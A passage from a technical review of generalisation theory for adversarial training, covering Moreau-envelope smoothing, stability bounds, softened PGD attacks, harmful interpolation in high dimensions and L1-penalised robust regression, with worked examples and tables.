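When F(w) = |w|, the envelope M(u) is the minimum over w of |w| + (p/2)(w − u)². Suppose u > 0. For positive w, the slope of this expression is 1 + p(w − u), which is zero at w = u − 1/p. If u is larger than 1/p, this is the minimiser and M(u) = u − 1/(2p). Otherwise, the minimiser is w = 0 and M(u) = pu²/2. Negative u works the same way. The envelope is a parabola for u between −1/p and 1/p, and a straight line on either side. Its slope changes at a rate of at most p, and its minimum is still 0 at u = 0.

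In the previous section, a step on |w| with step size 1 moved two runs at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 further apart. On the envelope with p = 1, the slopes at those points are 0.1 and −0.1, so a step with the same step size takes both runs to zero.

Averaging |w| over noise spread evenly between −1/p and 1/p gives exactly the envelope plus the constant 1/(2p), so random noise and the envelope smooth this function in almost the same way.

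*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* applies the envelope to the average adversarial loss R̂. Its method keeps two sets of weights, θ and a centre u, and alternates between two steps:

1. Run SGD on R̂(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖², computing attacks as usual, until θ is close to the minimiser θ(u).
2. Move u towards θ by a fraction αp of the distance between them. Since the gradient of M at u is p(u − θ(u)), this is approximately a gradient step of size α on the envelope.

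For a convex loss, the proof that this removes the attack term takes three steps:

1. Replacing one training example changes the gradient of R̂ by at most 2L/n. The quadratic term makes the inner problem strongly convex, so its minimiser can move by at most 2L/(pn), even if R̂ has kinks.
2. For the same u, the gradients of the two envelopes therefore differ by at most p · 2L/(pn) = 2L/n.
3. The envelope is convex and smooth with constant p. If α is at most 1/p, a step on it cannot push two runs apart, apart from the 2αL/n that comes from the different example.

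After T updates of u, the generalisation gap is at most 2L²αT/n, the same bound Hardt's team proved for smooth losses. Choosing αT = √n gives an excess adversarial risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate for convex losses of this kind.

The guarantee depends on solving the inner problem accurately. If θ ends a distance κ from the exact minimiser, the bound gains a term 2LpκαT, which shrinks as n grows only if κ does too. SGD needs on the order of n² steps to make κ small enough, or about 50,000 passes through CIFAR-10. Bassily's team had already shown that plain SGD reaches the same 1/√n rate with n² very small steps, so in the convex case the envelope gives a cleaner bound but doesn't save computation.

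An older method computes a separate envelope for each example and averages the envelopes. Its guarantee needs on the order of n^4.5 steps, and applying the method to a neural network would require storing a copy of the weights for every example or batch.

The envelope has a clearer advantage for non-convex losses. If the clean loss is smooth in the parameters, adding (l/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex for a large enough l. The adversarial loss also becomes convex with this term, because it is then a maximum of convex functions over the possible perturbations. With p > l, the inner problem is again strongly convex. For step sizes that fall as 1/t, the gap is then of order T^q/n for some q < 1, with no attack term. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition.

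### Experiments with the envelope

A toy experiment in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* uses the loss ‖θ − z‖₁, where z is a ten-dimensional Gaussian example. As the training set grew from 10 to 100,000 examples, the generalisation gap went to zero with the envelope but not with SGD. The SGD result is puzzling, because uniform convergence implies that the gap vanishes for any training method that keeps the ten weights within a fixed range.

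The experiments on image networks are more informative. With the envelope, test accuracy under attack no longer fell late in training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. "Extra data" means additional images with machine-generated labels.

| Training loss | Extra data | SGD (%) | Moreau envelope (%) | Gain (points) |
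|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial loss | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.7 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.3 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.3 |

These improvements are in test accuracy under attack, so the method does more than narrow the generalisation gap. Extra data added about 7.5 points with either method. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* presents this as support for its theory, in which the attack term and the sampling term are added together.

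But the evidence suggests that the gains come mainly from weight averaging, not from the smoothing. The algorithm's second step is a weighted average of old and new weights, and the experiments used the same averaging schedule as ordinary weight averaging. Ordinary averaging reached a comparable accuracy under attack without the quadratic term. Setting u equal to θ at each update removes the averaging but keeps the quadratic term, and accuracy was then similar to SGD's. For convex losses, the theory gives that version the same guarantee.

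### Two-layer networks without lazy training

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove bounds for a non-convex model, a two-class classifier with logistic loss and one layer of h hidden units. The outgoing weights have size 1/√h and stay fixed, while the incoming weights are trained and can start at any values. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The only assumption about the data distribution is that inputs have length at most B, even after an attack.

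The main idea is that the adversarial loss of a wide network is almost convex. If the slope of the activation changes at a rate of at most H, adding a quadratic with curvature HB²/√h is enough to make the loss convex. With H = B = 1 and 10,000 hidden units, that curvature is only 0.01. Over T steps of size α, the lack of convexity has little effect if

h ≥ H²B⁴α²(T + 1)²

Zhang and colleagues show that, under this condition, ordinary adversarial training is as stable as in the convex case, with a distance between runs of order α√T + αT/n. If each attack only comes within κ of the highest possible loss, the distance grows by a term of order √(καT).

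The condition lets the weights move much further than lazy training does. No gradient is longer than B, so T steps can move the weights by up to BαT, which the condition allows to be as large as √h/(HB). With H = B = 1, this is about 1 per hidden unit, far more than the limit of order 1/√h in the negative result on lazy training.

Training on the Moreau envelope removes the α√T term here too. However, the final bound on the adversarial risk is the same with and without it. For any comparison network θ, and with sufficiently accurate computations, the best model found during training has an expected adversarial risk of at most

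1.1 R(θ) + O((1 + B²‖θ − θ₀‖²)/√T)

where θ₀ now stands for the starting weights. This requires a width of order T or more, and T can be at most of order n². The smoothing does not improve the risk bound because the envelope lies slightly below the true loss, which adds an error of order B²/p. Without smoothing, the corresponding error is B²α/2. The step size can be at most 1/p, so the error from smoothing is at least twice as large. Each step on the envelope also requires solving a whole adversarial training problem.

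Because of the factor 1.1, this bound does not prove consistency. If the best network has an adversarial risk of 0.5, the bound stays above 0.55 with any amount of data. If a network close to the initial one has almost no adversarial risk, the factor hardly matters, and the bound falls to order 1/n after n² steps. For 50,000 examples, this requires a network width of order 2.5 billion.

For SGD that uses each example only once, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound without the factor 1.1 and without any smoothing. With exact attacks, the excess over any network at a distance D from the start is at most

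D²/(α(T + 1)) + B²α/2

Moving a network's weights by D changes its output on an input of length 1 by at most D. If the output starts at zero, D must therefore be about 5 to bring the logistic loss down to 0.007. With D = 5, H = B = 1 and T = 50,000, the best step size is 0.032 and the bound is also 0.032, compared with a loss of 0.69 for the null model. The bound requires a width of 2.5 million. It is much more informative than the earlier bounds for networks, but it is only useful if a robust network exists within distance 5 of the initial weights.

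### How sensitive the attack is to the weights

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, argue that the way PGD computes the attack causes robust overfitting. They point out that approximate smoothness gives the same constant for every way of choosing a perturbation within ε, including choosing no perturbation, so it can't explain why some attacks lead to more overfitting than others.

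PGD for L∞ attacks uses only the signs of the gradient. A tiny change in the weights can move one gradient coordinate from 0.0001 to −0.0001, and a single step of size 8/255 then shifts that colour value in the opposite direction. If this happens to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the attacked image moves by 2ε√d = 3.48 in L2 distance.

Tian and Mao measure this sensitivity by an attack's expansiveness, the largest possible ratio of the distance between two attacked inputs to the distance between the two sets of weights that produced them. They include only sets of weights more than c apart, because for the sign function the ratio can grow without bound as the weights get closer. With c = 0.01, the expansiveness can be as high as 348.

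A smoother attack replaces the sign of a gradient coordinate g with tanh(γg), which rises gradually from −1 to 1 and gets closer to the sign function as γ grows. Suppose the input gradient changes at a rate of at most 1 in both the weights and the inputs. For ten PGD steps of size 2/255, Tian and Mao's formula then limits the expansiveness to 1.13 at γ = 10. At γ = 100,000, the formula gives about 10²⁹, so the limit of 3.48/c applies instead.

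Let q be the expansiveness of the attack used in training. Tian and Mao bound the expected distance between two runs by

(2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + qL_z/β)^t, summed over t from 0 to T

where β and L_z have the same meaning as in the bound of Xiao and colleagues. The bound on the gap multiplies this by a constant that depends on the expansiveness of the attack used for testing. If that is finite, the bound shrinks as 1/n for a fixed number of steps, with no constant floor.

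However, the sum grows at least as fast as 2^T. After 100 steps, it equals 2¹⁰¹ − 1, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, even for an attack with zero expansiveness. The table compares the sum with the linear bound of Xiao and colleagues for T = 100, ε = 8/255, a step size of 1 and all other constants equal to 1.

| Training examples | Linear in T, constant floor (Xiao and colleagues) | Exponential in T, falls as 1/n (Tian and Mao) |
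|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.28 | at least 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10¹² | 6.27 | at least 5.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Unlimited | 6.27 | 0 |

Tian and Mao's bound becomes the smaller one only at about 8 × 10²⁹ examples. Unlike the exponential bound, the linear bound assumes a convex loss. But Tian and Mao's convex version only replaces the 2 in the sum with a 1, so the sum is just as large if qL_z/β is 1.

The bound grows so quickly partly because the proof replaces every step size with the largest permitted value, 1/β. Keeping a step size of 0.01 reduces the growth from 100% to 1% per step. For an attack with zero expansiveness, the recalculated bound is 0.00007 after 100 steps, compared with 0.063 for the linear bound at the same step size. However, the recalculated bound still exceeds 10²¹¹ after one pass through CIFAR-10.

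If the test attack uses the sign function, its expansiveness is unlimited, and Tian and Mao's bound also converges to a constant, which can be as large as 3.48 times the rate at which the loss changes with the input. So for the attack that most experiments use, the bound has no advantage with unlimited data.

### Training with a softer attack

Tian and Mao's experiments follow the set-up of Rice's team, with ten PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap shrank as γ fell from 100,000 towards 1. The test error under attack rose after the first learning-rate cut at γ = 100,000, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but not at γ = 10. The gap followed similar trends on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

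But the networks trained with small γ were not robust. Their error against the usual sign-based PGD was high even on the training images. Training with the raw gradient instead of its sign also gave a small gap and high error.

Lowering γ makes the attack weaker as well as smoother, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Suppose a gradient coordinate is 0.001. With the sign function, PGD reaches the limit of 8/255 in four steps. With γ = 10, each step is only 1% of its usual size, and ten steps reach only one-fortieth of the limit. As γ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training, whose robust generalisation gap is also small in theory.

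Tian and Mao also tried a family of attacks that take the steepest step in other norms. A parameter p, unrelated to the one in the Moreau envelope, selects the norm, and p = ∞ gives the sign function. Nearly all the attacks with p of 1.3 or more led to gaps above 30 percentage points. At p = 2, the step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, with no sign function, and the test error still rose late in training. The attack with p = 1 generalised well, but each of its steps changes a single colour value, so ten steps alter at most 10 of the 3,072. Attack strength would explain these results at least as well as the sign function would.

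Clean test error also fell as γ decreased. Tian and Mao suggest that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be a side effect of sign-based PGD. But weaker attacks would produce the same pattern, and in linear regression the trade-off exists even with exact L2 attacks and unlimited data, where the sign function is not used.

### Lower risk or only a smaller gap

Whether smoothing lowers the adversarial risk depends on what the smoothed procedure minimises. The Moreau envelope has the same minimisers as the average adversarial loss, so minimising it accurately loses no robustness on the training set. In the convex theory, the smaller generalisation gap therefore lowers the adversarial risk too. The Moreau envelope method is also the only one of the three with a measured gain against a strong independent attack, although weight averaging may explain that gain.

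Random noise changes the objective by an amount of order Lτ. It can lower the risk if it reduces the gap by more than this amount, but Xing and colleagues did not test that in their simulation.

Softening the attack means training on the loss under a weaker attack, which a model can minimise while remaining vulnerable to the original attack. In Tian and Mao's experiments, the softest attacks reduced only the generalisation gap.

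## What happens when inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples?

The consistency theorem for linear regression applies only when there are far more examples than dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear model can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Xing and colleagues prove that adversarial training then drives the training loss towards zero, while the trained model's adversarial risk stays close to that of the null model.

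### The interpolating solution

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and y the vector of labels. If d is larger than n, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy Xθ = y. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss, started at zero, converges to the shortest of them:

θ⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component orthogonal to all of those inputs. Such a component would make the weight vector longer without changing any training prediction.

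The adversarial loss under an L2 attack is (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², where r is the residual. The interpolating solution θ⁺ has r = 0 on every training example, so its adversarial training loss is ε²‖θ⁺‖².

This loss is small in high dimensions because the weight vector is short. If the input features are uncorrelated with variance 1, each training input has a squared length of about d, and different inputs are nearly orthogonal. Adding yᵢxᵢ/d to the weight vector is enough to fit the label yᵢ, and it adds only yᵢ²/d to the vector's squared length. The average squared label is v², which is also the risk of the null model, so ‖θ⁺‖² is about nv²/d.

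A new input is also nearly at right angles to all the training inputs, so θ⁺ predicts almost zero for it and generalises poorly.

A weak L2 attack gives adversarial training no reason to leave this solution. Write θ⁺ as a weighted sum of the training inputs with coefficients αᵢ. Letting one residual grow by a small amount t costs 2ε‖θ⁺‖t/n in training loss, and shortening the weights saves at most 2ε²|αᵢ|t. The interpolating solution therefore minimises the exact adversarial training loss as long as

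ε ≤ ‖θ⁺‖ / (n · max |αᵢ|)

### What adversarial training converges to

Lemma 1 of Xing and colleagues shows that if d/n tends to infinity, then with probability tending to 1, the interpolating solution's adversarial training loss divided by v² tends to 0 and its adversarial risk divided by v² tends to 1. This holds for the exact attack and for the surrogate attack with any ξ.

Theorem 5 extends the conclusion to adversarial training with the surrogate attack, provided that log n · √(n/d) tends to zero, the weights start at zero and the step size is small. The attack has no effect at zero weights, and the weights then stay so small that it changes the gradient by only a fraction of order √(n log n/d). Adversarial training therefore follows almost the same path as ordinary gradient descent, so ξ need not depend on n or d, whereas it did in the low-dimensional theorem.

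The theorem covers training only until the clean training loss drops below v²/log n. This threshold tends to zero very slowly as the number of examples n grows, from a third of the null model's risk at 20 examples to 9% at 50,000.

Theorem 6 gives the same result for lazily trained two-layer networks with smooth activations, and Theorem 7 gives it for those with ReLU. As in low dimensions, these networks behave like linear models, so they fail in the same way.

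### Working through the simulation

To illustrate Theorem 5, Xing and colleagues trained linear models on 20 examples with 1,000 inputs each. Ten of the true weights were 1 and the rest were 0, and the noise variance was 1, so v² = 11.

Fitting the signal contributes a fraction n/d of the true weights' squared length to ‖θ⁺‖², or 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Fitting the noise adds n/(d − n − 1) = 0.02, so ‖θ⁺‖² is 0.22 and ‖θ⁺‖ is about 0.47. The clean risk is the sum of 9.8 from the signal the model missed, 0.02 from the noise it learned, and 1 from the noise in new labels. Putting these values into the adversarial risk formula gives the following estimates.

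| ε | Training loss of θ⁺ | Adversarial risk of θ⁺ | Null model | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.82 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 10.85 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.0022 | 11.07 | 11 | 1.59 |

The reported curves agree with this. The training loss fell to around zero at all three attack strengths, and the curves overlapped, while the test loss levelled off well above zero. The runs used ξ = 0.5, and the surrogate attack vanishes on examples that the model fits exactly, so the surrogate training loss can reach zero even at ε = 0.1. Runs with the exact attack gave similar results, as the condition above predicts, because θ⁺ minimises the exact loss up to an ε of about 3 in this simulation.

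The attack causes little of the error. The interpolating solution is already almost as bad as the null model on clean data, and its excess risk is slightly lower at ε = 0.1 (9.48) than with no attack (9.82). Twenty examples are too few to determine 1,000 weights without further assumptions, such as sparsity, which an L1 penalty exploits.

A similar simulation used networks with 50 hidden units and a noise variance of 0.1. Adversarial training reduced the training loss as fast as ordinary training did, but the adversarial test loss stayed above 1. Theorem 6 would require far more than 90 million hidden units at these sizes, so the failure does not seem to depend on extreme width.

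### A fixed ratio of dimensions to examples

Xing and colleagues leave open the case where the input dimension d and the number of training examples n grow in proportion. Javanmard and colleagues had already derived exact limits for this case in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and L2 attacks. When d is larger than n, training with a small or moderate attack lowers the clean risk because the training acts as a regulariser. With ten examples per dimension, this benefit disappears, and increasing the attack strength soon raises the clean risk.

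In ordinary regression, the clean risk peaks near d = n, where the model can only just fit all the labels. Under adversarial training, the peak moves to larger d/n as ε grows. The condition for interpolation helps to explain this. As n increases with d/n fixed, the largest coefficient αᵢ grows relative to a typical one, so the highest ε at which training still interpolates falls slowly to zero. Adversarial training at any fixed ε therefore stops interpolating once n is large enough.

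In a linear model, the number of parameters equals the number of inputs, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate these effects with a two-layer network whose N hidden units have fixed random incoming weights, so training changes only the outgoing weights. The labels come from a linear model whose weight vector has length 1. With almost no attack, the more hidden units the better. With three training examples per input dimension, no label noise and an attack strength ε of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest when N is somewhat above the number of training examples, and adding more units raises it. With a weak attack and many examples per dimension, the best network can have fewer hidden units than examples.

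For ε of 1 or more, the trained network is worse than the null model at every plotted width. Attacks this large leave little room to improve on the null model, which makes the failure less serious. Without noise, the best linear model has an adversarial risk of 0.90 at ε = 1, compared with 1 for the null model. With a noise variance of 0.5, the null model becomes the best linear model at ε = 1.02.

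### Interpolation without label noise

Interpolation can do harm in ways other than fitting noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea et al., 2021) compares θ⁺ with ridge regression. Both models train on clean inputs with exact labels. The attacker may move test inputs only at right angles to the true weights, so the attack never changes the correct answer.

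Let p be the model's error along the true weights, which have length 1, and q the length of its weights at right angles to them. The adversarial risk is then

p² + (1 + ε²)q² + 2cεq√(p² + q²), with c = √(2/π)

The attacker can exploit only q. A ridge penalty shrinks q faster than it increases p, at least at first. Without an attack, the two errors, p and q, count equally and the best penalty is zero. With a strong enough attack, q counts for more and the best penalty is positive.

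The next table gives values of the limiting formula of Donhauser and colleagues at ε = 0.4, an attack strength they also use. The null model has a risk of 1 throughout.

| d/n | Clean risk of θ⁺ | Adversarial risk of θ⁺ | Adversarial risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Ridge always does better than the interpolating solution. The advantage is small at d/n = 2. It is larger at d/n = 8, but only because the best penalty shrinks the model almost to the null model.

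Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against L∞ attacks on 1,000 examples, each with 8,000 inputs, only one of which determined the label. If they kept weakening the ridge penalty after the model classified every attacked training example correctly, its error on new attacked examples rose. Stopping training early reduced this error, as the penalty did. The error still rose with a weaker penalty when the training attacks could not move an example across the true boundary, so label noise was not the cause.

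The proposed explanation, supported by simulations but not proved, is that an unpenalised classifier maximises its margin on the hardest training example by spreading weight over many inputs, which helps an L∞ attacker. A penalised classifier has a larger average margin and concentrates its weight on fewer inputs. Flipping some training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust because it could no longer fit all the examples, but a well-chosen penalty worked better.

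### Inputs with very little variance

Xing and colleagues assume that the variance of the data in every direction stays between two positive constants. Without the lower limit, interpolation can be harmless on clean data, because a model can learn the signal from a few directions with high variance and fit the noise using a huge number of directions with tiny variance.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise variance 1. Ten inputs have variance 1 and true weights of 1, and a million others have variance 0.00001 and true weights of 0. The low-variance inputs add about 10 to each example's squared length, which acts on the other ten weights like a mild ridge penalty. The interpolating solution therefore recovers those ten weights to within about 1%, apart from sampling error. It fits the remaining noise with weights on the low-variance inputs, and the squares of these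 weights sum to about 1,000/10 = 100. On clean data, these weights add only 0.001 to the risk, which totals 1.01, almost the lowest possible.

An attacker, however, can change an input by more than it naturally varies. At ε = 0.5, the long weight vector raises the adversarial risk to about 37, compared with 11 for the null model and 5.39 for the best linear model. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the shortest interpolating solution is always vulnerable in this setting. They also show that, under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the clean and adversarial risks small.

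This result is about ordinary training. In the example, the interpolating solution minimises the adversarial training loss only for ε up to about 0.03. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training would leave some of the noise unfitted, which allows a shorter weight vector.

Changing the interpolation method would not avoid the problem in regression with noisy labels. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) keep the dimension fixed, allow any sufficiently regular true function, and prove a lower limit on the adversarial risk of every method that fits the training labels exactly. On clean data, some interpolating methods achieve the best possible rate because they can follow a good estimate almost everywhere and jump to the noisy label only at each training point. An attacker can move a new input onto one of those points, so the lower limit contains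 an extra term, the expected value of the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach.

More data increases this term. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and an L∞ attack has strength 0.05, so the attacker can reach 1% of the square. With 100 examples, about one training point is in reach and the term is roughly 0.8 times the noise variance. With 10,000 examples it is about 8 times the noise variance, and with a million about 16 times. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, and methods that leave large enough residuals avoid it.

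### Interpolating networks that resist attacks

In classification, by contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, argue that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible adversarial risk under moderate attacks. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that this analysis doesn't show that the trained classifier has a small training error under attack. They prove both small training error under attack and nearly optimal adversarial risk for two-layer networks with smooth activations or ReLU, without relying on lazy training.

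The data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise in each coordinate, and a small fraction β of the labels is wrong. Under conditions on the dimension d, the number of training examples n and the length of μ, adversarial training against L2 attacks brings the training loss under attack close to zero. The trained model gives every attacked training example its assigned label, even when that label is wrong. On new examples, the error under attack exceeds β by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the signal gets stronger, provided that the attack size ε is at most a constant fraction of ‖μ‖²√(n/d).

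A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖ = 50 and β = 10%, the noise has variance 1 per coordinate, and the classifier's weights are the average of yx over the training set. The weight vector then has a length of about 108, so an attack with ε = 5 lowers any margin by about 540.

- On a mislabelled training example, the example's own noise contributes d/n = 10,000 to the margin, and the cluster signal subtracts 2,000. The margin of 8,000 easily survives the attack.
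- On a new example with a correct label, the margin is about 2,000 with a standard deviation of 108. The attack leaves 1,460, still more than 13 standard deviations above zero.

The classifier has memorised the wrong labels, but the memorised part points in directions that hardly affect new inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem with 100 training examples, 10% wrong labels and a ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units. With 1,000 dimensions and an attack a tenth as long as μ, the training loss under attack went to zero while the test error under attack approached 10%. A weaker signal, more dimensions or a stronger attack increased the test error. The proof requires far more dimensions than the experiment used, at least of order n² log n for n training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 27 billion values per image, while the actual images have 3,072.

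### Why the two theorems disagree

Both proofs show that adversarial training stays close to the path of ordinary training, so the outcomes differ mainly because of what ordinary training can learn from the data.

The most important difference is the strength of the signal. Xing and colleagues bound the variance in every direction from above and below, so the direction of the true weights stands out little from the others. In the cluster example, the variance is 2,501 along μ and 1 in every other direction. For smooth activations, Wang and colleagues' conditions imply that ‖μ‖² grows at least as fast as n. The cluster example also has no directions of vanishing variance, which made interpolation harmless on clean data in regression.

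Scoring only the sign of the prediction also helps, but only when the signal is strong. In the simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 input dimensions, the interpolating model's prediction has the same sign as the true linear function on only about 54% of new examples. In the cluster example without wrong labels, least squares predicts about 0.2 where the label is 1. Its squared error is 0.64, not much better than the null model's error of 1, but its predictions almost always have the correct sign.

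Peng and Yang's lower bound does not carry over to the clusters because the inputs are too far apart. In Peng and Yang's setting, an attacker can move a new input onto a training point with a noisy label. In the cluster example, even two inputs from the same cluster are about 1,400 apart, so an attack of strength 5 cannot bring a new input near a memorised one.

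## When does an L1 penalty restore robust generalisation?

In the simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 inputs, only ten of the true weights were non-zero. Xing and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty can make adversarial training consistent when the true weights are sparse, provided that the most robust model is sparse too.

### Is the most robust model sparse?

For linear regression on Gaussian data under an L2 attack, the adversarial risk is q² + 2cεq‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖², where q is the standard deviation of the residual and c ≈ 0.798, as before. Away from the kinks, its gradient is zero at the minimum:

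(1 + cε‖θ‖/q) Σ(θ − θ₀) + (cεq/‖θ‖ + ε²) θ = 0

Let κ be the second bracket divided by the first. Then Σ(θ − θ₀) + κθ = 0, and the most robust model is

θ° = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ₀

Ridge regression with penalty κ and unlimited data has the same solution. Since κ depends on θ°, we have to solve for it numerically. The surrogate attack gives the same form with a different κ.

If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, then θ° = θ₀/(1 + κ), so zero weights stay zero. In the simulation's data model at ε = 0.5, κ is 0.23, and the ten non-zero weights fall from 1 to 0.81.

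Correlation between inputs changes this. For example, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the true weights are (1, 0) and the noise variance is 1, then at ε = 0.5, κ is almost 1 and the most robust model has weights of about (0.40, 0.24). The second input has no effect of its own on the label, but it carries much of the same information as the first. Splitting a total weight of 0.64 between the two reduces the L2 norm from 0.64 to 0.47, which weakens the attack. The adversarial risk is 1.65, compared with 1.76 for the best model that uses only the first input and 2 for the null model.

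For general correlation ρ, the second weight is ρκ/((1 + κ)² − ρ²), which is zero only if ρ or κ is zero. Without label noise, κ is zero when the attack strength is below a threshold, so the most robust model is (1, 0) despite the correlation. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) gives a formula for this threshold, which is 0.48 for this pair.

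Correlations among the relevant inputs, or among the irrelevant ones, are harmless. If no relevant input is correlated with an irrelevant one, Σ splits into two blocks and θ° is zero on the irrelevant block.

### The guarantee

Theorem 9 of Xing and colleagues concerns the model that minimises the average surrogate loss plus λ‖θ‖₁. As before, v² is the average of y², and s now counts the non-zero weights of θ°. The conditions are:

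- The data follow the Gaussian linear model with Σ = I, and θ₀ is sparse.
- The L2 attack is weaker than the null-model threshold, so ε < ‖θ₀‖/(cv).
- The penalty shrinks as data grow, but λ/v stays above a large constant times √(s log d/n).
- The smoothing constant ξ also shrinks, with ξ/v² tending to zero faster than λ/v.

Then, with probability tending to 1, the excess adversarial risk divided by v² tends to zero, and the L1 distance between the trained weights and θ° is at most a constant times λ.

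The bound depends on the number of inputs, d, only through its logarithm, so d can be far larger than n. But the theorem covers the exact minimiser of the penalised loss and does not show that gradient descent finds it. The L1 penalty also adds a kink to the loss wherever a weight is zero, and the surrogate attack does not remove it. Xing and colleagues suggest smoothing the penalty as future work.

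### How the proof works

Let Δ be the difference between the trained weights and θ°, with Δ_S denoting its entries on the s inputs that θ° uses and Δ_N denoting the rest.

1. Moving from θ° to the trained weights lowers the L1 norm by at most ‖Δ_S‖₁ − ‖Δ_N‖₁. The trained weights minimise the penalised loss, so the training loss can rise by at most λ times that amount.
2. The expected gradient at θ° is zero, so the training gradient there is only sampling noise. If no entry of it exceeds g, convexity implies that the training loss falls by at most g‖Δ‖₁. Together with step 1, this gives (λ − g)‖Δ_N‖₁ ≤ (λ + g)‖Δ_S‖₁. With λ = 2g, the error on the unused inputs is at most three times the error on the used ones.
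3. For any Δ of this kind, the training loss curves upwards at a rate proportional to ‖Δ‖². A large Δ would therefore raise the loss by more than step 1 allows.

In ordinary regression, step 3 relies on the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires ‖XΔ‖²/n to be at least a positive constant times ‖Δ‖². No data set with fewer examples than inputs can satisfy this for every Δ. With 300 examples and 1,000 inputs, the weights can move in 700 independent directions without changing any training prediction. The condition is called restricted because it only has to hold for the vectors that pass step 2, which concentrate on a few inputs. With random data, the directions that leave predictions unchanged usually spread over many inputs, so step 2 excludes them.

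An attack makes the condition harder to verify because the curvature of the loss then depends on the weights. In ordinary regression, the curvature comes from the matrix XᵀX/n, which is the same for all weights. The adversarial loss also contains 2ε‖θ‖|r|, the product of the weight vector's length and the size of the residual. This term can contribute negative curvature when one factor grows while the other shrinks.

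Xing and colleagues show that the remaining curvature is at least ε²(1 − 2/π), or about 0.36ε². This bound is only 0.0036 at ε = 0.1 and falls to zero when there is no attack, even though the ordinary lasso works well in that case. The bound is weak because the proof drops some terms near the end. Keeping them gives a lower bound of 1 + ε² − 2cε, which is 0.85 at ε = 0.1 and never less than 0.36.

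### How many examples it takes

For s = 10 and d = 1,000, s log d is about 69. With 20 examples, as in the simulation that motivated the penalty, √(s log d/n) is 1.9, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the prescribed λ is 6.2. On uncorrelated data without an attack, any λ above 2 shrinks a true weight of 1 to zero. The prescribed λ drops below 2 only after about 190 examples. With 6,908 examples it is 0.33, which leaves each true weight at about 0.83.

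The ordinary lasso needs a smaller penalty, of order σ√(log d/n), and Xing, Zhang and Cheng quote its L2 error as order σ√(s log d/n). The last step in the proof of Theorem 9 gives an L2 error of order √s·λ and an L1 error of order sλ. The stated L1 rate of λ therefore holds only if s stays fixed as the data grow. The table compares the two methods with all constants set to 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Examples needed to reach 0.1 |
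|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso, penalty divided by σ | √(log d/n) | 691 |
| Ordinary lasso, L2 error divided by σ | √(s log d/n) | 6,908 |
| Theorem 9, penalty divided by v | √(s log d/n) | 6,908 |
| Theorem 9, L2 error divided by v | s√(log d/n) | 69,078 |

The extra factor of √s in Theorem 9 is probably unnecessary. Each entry of the gradient at θ° is an average of n terms of size about v, and the largest sampling error among d such averages is normally of order v√(log d/n). A penalty of that size would reduce the L2 error to v√(s log d/n), which is the lasso's rate with v in place of σ.

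Replacing σ with v still matters because v includes the signal, so this bound does not disappear when labels are noiseless, as the ordinary lasso's error does. Part of that difference is unavoidable because the most robust weights depend on the covariance Σ. Xing, Zhang and Cheng prove that when Σ is unknown, no method can recover those weights exactly from finite data at every attack strength, even without label noise.

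Theorem 9 has loose constants, but it is a large improvement on the guarantee for unpenalised training, which requires d log n/√n to be small. With d = 1,000 inputs, reducing that ratio to 0.1 takes about 62 billion examples.

### Sparsity and the shape of the attack

The Rademacher bounds suggest penalising the dual of the attack norm. For an L2 attack, this dual is also the L2 norm, but Theorem 9 uses an L1 penalty.

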